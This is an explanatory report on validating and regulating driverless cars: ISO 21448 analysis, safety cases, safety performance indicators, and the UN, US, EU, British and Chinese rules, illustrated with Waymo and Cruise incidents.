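The engineers also need a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. By the rule of three, 120 million freeway miles without a wrong entry into a coned-off lane would be enough, but driving that far before launch is impractical. If cars meet a coned-off lane once every 2,000 miles, those miles include 60,000 closures. Test cars sent to known roadworks might meet one every 20 miles and pass 60,000 closures in 1.2 million miles. That is 99% less driving, but the substitution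 works only if planned roadworks resemble the closures that crews set up in a hurry after a crash.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed published methods for shortening road testing and found that all of them had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. This conclusion is more credible because the car-parts supplier Continental funded the work and would presumably save money on shorter tests.

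The engineers then look for weaknesses that could send the car into the lane, together with the triggering conditions that would expose them.

| Part of the system | Possible insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detects single cones but doesn't join them into a barrier | Fallen or widely spaced cones |
| Map | Contains only closures announced in advance | A crew closes a lane after a crash |
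| Planning | Rates a merging vehicle as more dangerous than a closed lane | A truck merges beside the car where the cones begin |
| Remote assistance | The agent's view shows too little of the road ahead | The closure begins on a bend |

ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with others. Suppose a car's map omits a lane closure marked by cones, and a weakness in its planning software makes it enter the lane even when it has detected the closure. The gap in the map is harmless by itself if the car detects the cones. The planning weakness is enough to cause hazardous behaviour without any other fault, so the engineers should repair it first.

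The standard's options for reducing the risk include changing the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person. The developer could train the detector to join separate cones into a line, and make the planner brake behind the merging truck instead of crossing the cones. It could also keep its cars off freeways until the changes are ready, but it can't hand control to a passenger in a driverless taxi. After any change, the engineers return to the specification and repeat the analysis, because the change could create a new risk, such as a rear-end crash when the car brakes behind the truck.

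For known scenarios, engineers test the sensing, planning and vehicle controls separately, then test the whole car. They decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as any wheel crossing a line of cones. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long fleet trials.

Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a trial has left undiscovered. The chance that the next closure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of closures seen. If a trial includes 1,000 closures and 30 kinds appear only once, about 3% of future closures will be of kinds not seen in the trial. The result depends on how finely the engineers divide closures into kinds, and it doesn't show whether the new kinds are dangerous. The estimate is most useful for checking whether new kinds appear less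 often as the trial continues.

If the results meet the targets, the engineers recommend release and then monitor the cars in service, partly to check whether the developer's estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. ISO added a clause on this monitoring in the 2022 edition of the standard.

### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers often draw the breakdown as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which ISO illustrated in an annex to its 2021 draft of ISO 21448. The table shows a small part of a safety case for the coned-off lane, again with invented results.

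| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On freeways in its ODD, the car wrongly enters a coned-off lane at most once per 20,000 closures |
| Argument | The car detects closures in time (claim A), never crosses a line of cones it has detected (claim B), and was tested on closures like those it will meet (claim C) |
| Evidence | No wrong entries at 60,000 closures on the road; no crossings in 15,625 simulated merges; a comparison of the test closures with road crews' records |
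| Counter-argument | Most test closures were planned, with upright and evenly spaced cones, while crews set up emergency closures in a hurry |
| Reply | The tests included 3,000 emergency closures, and the cars entered none of them |

The reply is insufficient because, by the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an error show only that the error rate at emergency closures is probably below one in 1,000. That limit is 20 times as high as the claim allows. The developer needs data from more emergency closures or a weaker claim. It can't exclude emergency closures from the ODD, because it doesn't know where they will happen.

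Field data can also overturn a claim, and the amount of data needed depends on how the claim is worded. A single log of a car crossing cones that it had detected disproves claim B. The main claim allows an average of one wrong entry per 20,000 closures, so one entry doesn't disprove it. But if the fleet passed 20,000 closures in a month and entered five of them, the developer should withdraw the main claim, because the chance of five or more entries would be at most 0.4% if the claim were true.

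If five cars followed one another into the same road closure, that would be weaker evidence about the overall rate, but it would disprove any claim that the operator redirects its other cars after the first mistake.

Once the developer withdraws the claim, the argument no longer justifies driving on freeways, and the cars should stay off them until the developer has new evidence. Besides repairing the software, engineers need to find out why the earlier evidence supported a false claim and whether other claims depend on the same evidence. For example, if simulated trucks merged less aggressively than real ones, the simulations may also have missed problems on ordinary entrance ramps.

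Developers can also mistake evidence of a thorough search for evidence of safety. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that builds simulated scenes with features such as hidden objects and narrow passages, then flags each scene in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Developers can cite the results to show that they tested systematically and logged the failures they found, but each failure counts against a claim that the vehicle is safe until someone fixes it and tests the fix.

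### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator connects a claim in the safety case to a measurement from the road. It has a threshold at which the developer must treat the claim as doubtful. UL 4600 calls for such indicators, and the developer of the freeway taxis might choose these:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects closures in time | Distance at which it first detects the closure | Under 155 m at more than one closure in 1,000 |
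| It never crosses cones it has detected | Crossings in the logs | One |
| It enters at most one closed lane per 20,000 closures | Wrong entries | Four in a batch of 20,000 closures |
| Remote agents judge closures correctly | Wrong answers found by later review | More than one in 1,000 |

A car at 65 mph needs about 155 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s². Every closure the car detects provides a detection distance, so the developer could notice within days that a software release has shortened that distance, before any car enters a closed lane. Entries into closed lanes measure the danger more directly but are too rare to give an early warning. Even if the true rate were exactly at the permitted limit, four or more entries would occur by chance in about 2% of batches, so the developer should expect an occasional false alarm.

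The indicators also need data that doesn't depend on the car's own perception. If a car misses a row of cones completely, its log contains neither a closure nor a short detection distance, so the first indicator may stay within its threshold even as the cars get worse at detecting cones. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing the fleet's routes with road authorities' records of closures, or by searching the recordings with separate software.

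A figure is a safety performance indicator only if the developer can say which claim in the safety case would fail when the figure worsens. Companies collect many other figures, such as miles per disengagement, that may show progress but don't test a particular claim.

### Objections and published evidence

A developer can follow all of these standards and still release a dangerous car, because they set no maximum crash rate. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", without giving a numerical limit. In the freeway example, removing the safety factor would double the number of wrong entries the developer accepts, and the developer could defend keeping or removing it under ISO 21448.

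The amount of testing needed is also unsettled. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. But a Level 2 driver watches the road constantly and can catch errors that a Level 3 user might not notice. Systems at the higher levels would need far more test driving than anyone could do if the amount were calculated as it was for the coned-off lane.

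Defenders of process standards have two good reasons for leaving a universal crash rate out of an international standard. Human drivers crash far more often in some cities than in others, so one rate would not suit every place. An auditor can also check the hazard analysis, test results and reasoning before launch, but not whether the crash rate will be low. Defenders can also point out that ISO/TS 5083 includes examples of numerical risk criteria and collision-rate calculations. None of this explains why a company should keep its own number private.

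Learned components are harder to verify than conventional software, in which an engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and check that tests have run every line. In a neural network, one test image may run nearly all the code, because the network applies the same arithmetic to every image. Full code coverage therefore reveals almost nothing about which scenes the network will misread. Engineers also cannot write a complete rule for what a traffic cone looks like, which is why they train a network.

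ISO/PAS 8800 replaces some of those line-by-line requirements with requirements for the data and the component's measured performance. A developer might require the training set to include fallen cones, though someone must still think of that case, and require the detector to find 99% of cones in a test set. That percentage doesn't translate directly into a risk for the car. If misses were independent, the detector would almost never miss every cone at a closure with 20, but low sun could hide them all at once, so the developer still has to test the complete driving system on whole closures.

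The most serious objection to the safety case is that the developer writes it. The developer selects the claims, gathers the evidence and benefits if the case is accepted, so it may search harder for support than for counter-arguments, even without intending to mislead. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition of UL 4600, replaced the term "self-audit" with "self-assessment", which more accurately describes a developer's review of its own work. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment.

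Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, told UL that the safety-case approach offers the flexibility that a fast-changing technology needs. The developer also understands its system better than any outsider, so it is well placed to write the first draft. These points justify letting the developer write the case, but not letting it make the final judgment on it.

Waymo has published more about its method than about the contents of its safety case. Waymo (2023) described a Case Credibility Assessment, which examines how credible the arguments and evidence are. The company also says it reassesses safety continually, for instance when it enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo (2025) announced a paper on the twelve acceptance criteria it applies before deployment and how it decides whether to deploy. An outsider can use these documents to judge whether Waymo's method is sensible,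 but not whether its conclusions about safety are correct.

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, reviewed how the company writes claims, identifies evidence and manages its safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they follow the written policies. The auditors confirmed that the programme follows an industry guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium and satisfies ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance arguments. The announcement includes no findings on whether particular claims in the safety case are true.

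Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, the same month it repaired the school-bus defect. A company can therefore have a well-managed safety case while its cars have a dangerous defect. An auditor could test a claim directly, such as the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, by finding every school-bus encounter in the fleet's logs and counting how often a car failed to stay stopped.

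## Approval, monitoring and recall under the law

In Europe, Japan and China, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a self-driving car. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government steps in if it later finds a defect. A UN framework that governments adopted on 24 June 2026 should fit both systems. It relies more on safety cases and reports from the road than on tests. At the end of November, it did not yet bind any manufacturer.

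### Approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits its design to a public authority, which checks it against the rules before the first car goes on sale. The authority can withdraw its approval if the cars later prove unsafe. Japan and the countries of the European Union belong to a 1958 UN agreement under which members recognise each other's approvals.

In the United States, a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, tyres and windscreen wipers. None of these standards yet covers how well an ADS drives. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard even if no federal official has examined its driving software. As Consumer Reports pointed out to NHTSA in February 2026, federal oversight comes mainly from enforcement and defect investigations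 once the vehicles are on the road.

| Authority | Check before launch | How it learns of failures | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-approval authority | Reviews the manufacturer's evidence and may run its own tests | The manufacturer's reports and its own checks | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| NHTSA | None, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Crash reports, complaints and news coverage | Demand records, order a recall and seek fines |
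| NTSB | None | Its own investigations | Recommend changes |
| California's DMV | Reviews an application for a permit | Collision reports, police and news coverage | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

Approval before sale can't catch an error that a later software update introduces. Waymo's August 2025 update, which made cars drive off while school buses were still stopped, came years after the company's first driverless rides. Even under type approval, catching that error would have depended on how Waymo checked its updates and how quickly it reported violations.

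### Two documents with different legal force

The UN framework consists of Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. The United States and China are members of only the 1998 agreement.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for the Regulation. On 30 July 2026, about a month after the vote, the United Nations (2026) issued the notice that started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the 1958 agreement's members object, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Members that object are not bound by it, and members that accept it can postpone applying it.

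GTR No. 26 needs no such waiting period, because the vote established it, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Under the 1998 agreement, each member should start the process of bringing all or part of a GTR into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A member that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. The United States voted in favour, which commits it to considering the rules but doesn't require Waymo or any other US company to follow them.

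### What manufacturers would have to do

*UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the main duties in the draft global technical regulation. *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the three kinds of testing.

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | The company manages safety from development through to operation, and auditors check how it does so |
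| Testing | The company tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its methods are credible |
| Safety case | The company submits claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |
| Data recording | Each vehicle stores safety-relevant data about the ADS |
| In-service monitoring | The company tracks how its vehicles perform and reports critical and significant occurrences |

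The draft of January 2026 also contained absolute rules of conduct. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, quotes one in its comments to NHTSA: the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". It calls this rule unachievable because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The objection is partly overstated, since the rule covers only collisions that the ADS causes. A car hit from behind at a red light, for example, would not normally have caused the crash. But cause is hard to judge, as noted in a footnote to the draft, and the judgement may depend on who makes it. In California's collision reports, manufacturers usually blamed the other road user.

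Another rule requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the taxi detected a collision but misread its type, so it pulled over and dragged the woman it had hit. A rule covering every type of collision would have kept it stationary. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A long wait is a problem on a freeway, where a stationary car can cause a second crash.

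The testing rules go into much more detail. A manufacturer may have to document the qualifications of the staff who run a simulation to show that it is credible. The Alliance considers this too prescriptive, and also complains that the draft gives no benchmark for how much testing is enough. Staging a sample of the simulated failures on a track would be better evidence that the simulator is realistic than staff qualifications are.

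According to Consumer Reports, the draft sets out three kinds of report for cars already on the road: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on wider trends. Reporting triggers include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The collision at the police-controlled junction in Austin would have met the towing trigger.

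The Alliance argues that these triggers are too broad. Someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and minor sensor damage can leave a self-driving car undrivable. It recommends using the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order, but that order also uses towing as a trigger for self-driving crashes, so the change would make little difference to which towed vehicles are covered.

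### The competent and careful driver

Under the framework, an ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers. It is also harder to apply because nobody has measured how often competent and careful drivers crash.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the standard as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it and can combine several approaches, none of which the guidance presumes is better than another. A British proposal for the same text, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, names two such approaches: comparing the ADS with a reference driver and assessing its behaviour.

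The collision with a child in Santa Monica shows how much the choice of assessment could matter. Waymo compared its car with a modelled driver going at the same speed, and the car did better. Assessors looking at behaviour could also ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school, and a car that passed the first assessment could fail this one. If the manufacturer chooses the approach, the approval authority has to be willing to reject an approach that hides a weakness.

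Consumer Reports and the Alliance both told NHTSA that the standard needs objective criteria. Consumer Reports wants criteria that let NHTSA check whether a manufacturer has complied, while the Alliance warns against writing the comparison into law before anyone can measure it and prefers performance measures for particular scenarios.

### Why there are few pass-or-fail tests

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (reported in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An approval authority may still run its own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims.

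A fixed test works well for brakes because stopping from a given speed on a given surface is much the same task everywhere, but driving varies far more. Suppose an authority set 50 scenes and ran each one 20 times. By the rule of three, a car that passed all 1,000 runs would probably fail less than 0.3% of the time in those scenes, but the test would not measure its failure rate in any others. If the authority published the scenes, a developer could also train its software on them. A scene can also easily leave out the combination of conditions that exposes a weakness. The taxi in Austin, for example, would probably have passed a test with a police officer standing in plain view.

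The disadvantage is that two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Regulation No. 185 makes this more serious because countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. The guidance document adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that it is meant to make decisions more consistent and that the working group submitted it for the UN vehicle forum's session of 16–20 November.

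### Proposals from October 2026

The group that drafted the framework began planning amendments in Sydney in October 2026. In a paper dated 2 October, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For an event like the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, a useful plan would cover how to free stalled cars in the right order and keep a telephone line open for first responders.

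The Commission also wants measurable criteria for reportable occurrences, clearer links between a reported failure and a review of the approval, and a division of responsibility between the company that designs an automated driving system and the one that operates it. Britain suggested considering how a car should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive, a problem that also occurred in San Francisco.

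Britain listed many defects in the text that governments had approved in June, including a logically inconsistent definition of a critical occurrence, the lack of a definition for "area of operation", and some requirements with no matching method of assessment. Japan proposed working out what rules end-to-end systems need, because their errors are hard to reproduce and trace.

Another Commission paper tested possible early-warning measures on human drivers' data, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This means the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is promising for rear-end crashes, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on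 following distance would still be false. Following distance also would not reveal that a car had failed to retain an officer's command.

None of these proposals is law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects intermediate drafts of its amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

### European, British and Chinese rules

The European Union already has approval rules for driverless vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer must document that its ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout the system's lifetime. It must also have a safety management system and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

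The 2022 rules are unusual in including a numerical example of acceptable risk, one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, compared with about one per 90 million for US drivers. The figure is a starting point for argument, because a manufacturer can justify a different measure.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and commits an offence if it withholds certain safety information or gives false information. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

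China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules drew on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions, so the safety threshold and reporting duties are probably at least similar to those in the UN framework. Japan, which helped lead the UN work, has required local permission for driverless services since 2023.

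### From an investigation to a recall

US law also sets a safety threshold, which is that a vehicle must not pose an "unreasonable risk". NHTSA mostly decides what that means one defect at a time. Before the Standing General Order, it learned of self-driving crashes haphazardly, from news reports, police referrals or the companies themselves. Following up crash reports filed under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). These figures include Level 2 systems.

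An investigation can go through several stages:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators ask the manufacturer for records and decide whether there may be a safety defect.
2. If they need more evidence, they open an engineering analysis, which can include tests and comparisons with other vehicles.
3. If NHTSA concludes that there is a defect, it can ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and then order one, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.
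4. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy is adequate and covers the right vehicles.

Manufacturers can file a recall at any stage, and most do so before NHTSA orders one. Waymo filed its school-bus recall 54 days after NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA opened its recall query 11 months later.

NHTSA doesn't approve a remedy before the manufacturer uses it, so a recall query may be the first official check on whether a software repair worked. In an ordinary mechanical recall, the main difficulty is getting owners to bring their cars in. A robotaxi company can update every car within days or weeks, so the harder task is checking that the new software drives correctly. Recall reports would therefore be more useful if they included the developer's test results.

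### Recommendations and permits

The NTSB investigates crashes independently of NHTSA and determines their probable cause, but it can't order a recall or fine a company. It can only make recommendations, which the recipients can reject. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for example, it recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, but NHTSA's guidance on self-driving systems is still voluntary. The NTSB's advantage is that it can examine everything that contributed to a crash, including staffing, company culture and the regulator's own decisions.

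States can act faster than either federal body. They license drivers and write traffic laws, and some issue permits for driverless cars. In California, a company needs permits from the DMV for testing and for public use, and from the Public Utilities Commission for carrying paying passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit without waiting for a defect investigation, as it did with Cruise in 2023. It can also restrict where the cars drive, and it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Its decisions apply only in California, and other states have different permit rules.

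A federal standard for self-driving software could reduce these powers, because a state generally can't enforce its own vehicle safety standard on a matter that a federal one already covers. The Alliance believes differing state rules add cost and delay, and asked for an analysis of how a federal version of the GTR would affect those rules. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their authority. In its December 2024 survey, 52% of US adults said local governments should keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars use their roads, and 21% said they should not.

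The case for letting states keep some authority is strong as long as no federal body can suspend a robotaxi service as quickly as California can. Uniform rules for vehicle design would still make sense, because building a different car for each state would be impractical.

### Federal rules in progress

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for self-driving systems. By law, the requirements must be practicable and stated in objective terms, so NHTSA cannot simply copy the phrase "competent and careful" from the GTR.

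Other NHTSA proposals would adapt old standards to cars without manual controls, without adding any test of how the car drives. They would drop the requirements for a gear display and for windscreen wiping and defrosting, change where the tyre label goes, and clarify how the brake rules apply.

Until the changes take effect, a company needs an exemption to sell such cars or run them commercially. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, has asked to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US Seeks Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis Without Steering Wheels* (2026). When NHTSA (2026) invited comments in March, it reported that the petition covers parts of eight standards.

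Under a process that NHTSA introduced in June 2025, an exemption comes with an operational authorisation that sets terms for how the exempted cars may operate. NHTSA can tighten or relax these terms as the software changes or safety problems appear. This is close to approval before launch, but whether a car needs it depends on the car's controls, not on how well it drives. NHTSA could restrict a robotaxi because it has no steering wheel, while the same driving system in an ordinary car would need no federal permission. Once the old standards no longer require manual controls, fewer companies will need exemptions, so NHTSA will lose some of this power unless its new performance requirements replace it.

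NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, construction zones, remote assistance and safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Congress has debated self-driving legislation for years, but a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 never became law. The changes NHTSA described in July 2026 all use its existing legal powers.

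### Outcome thresholds or process rules

An outcome threshold limits how often the cars may, for example, crash or wrongly enter a closed lane. Process rules require the company to look for hazards, keep records and correct what it finds. The Alliance favours outcome thresholds, arguing that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. It also warns that these rules expose confidential information and add cost. The AAMVA (2026), which represents state motor vehicle administrators, also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

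Carmakers have an interest in keeping regulators out of their internal work, but the argument is sound, though limited. Waymo passed an audit of its safety programme in the same month it repaired the school-bus defect. A threshold would also let the public see how much risk the regulator has accepted.

Nobody can check before launch whether a fleet meets a threshold for rare crashes. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet met the European example threshold of one death per 10 million hours, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 30 mph that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo had driven without a human behind the wheel by June 2026. Process rules can apply from the first day, and they can require a company to look for hazards that no regulator has listed.

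Consumer Reports asks for both, with objective criteria and an independent assessment of each safety case. Otherwise, it argues, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its survey, 79% of US adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test", in which a self-driving car would have to show that it detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does. Such a test would catch only basic weaknesses, but it would be a reasonable minimum requirement.

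Regulators could set similar minimum requirements for hazards that have already caused problems. For example, they could require every new software release to remain stopped in a large set of recorded school-bus scenes, and keep some of the scenes secret so that developers can't train on them. Such a test would be objective enough for a federal standard and might have caught Waymo's August 2025 release before it reached the road.
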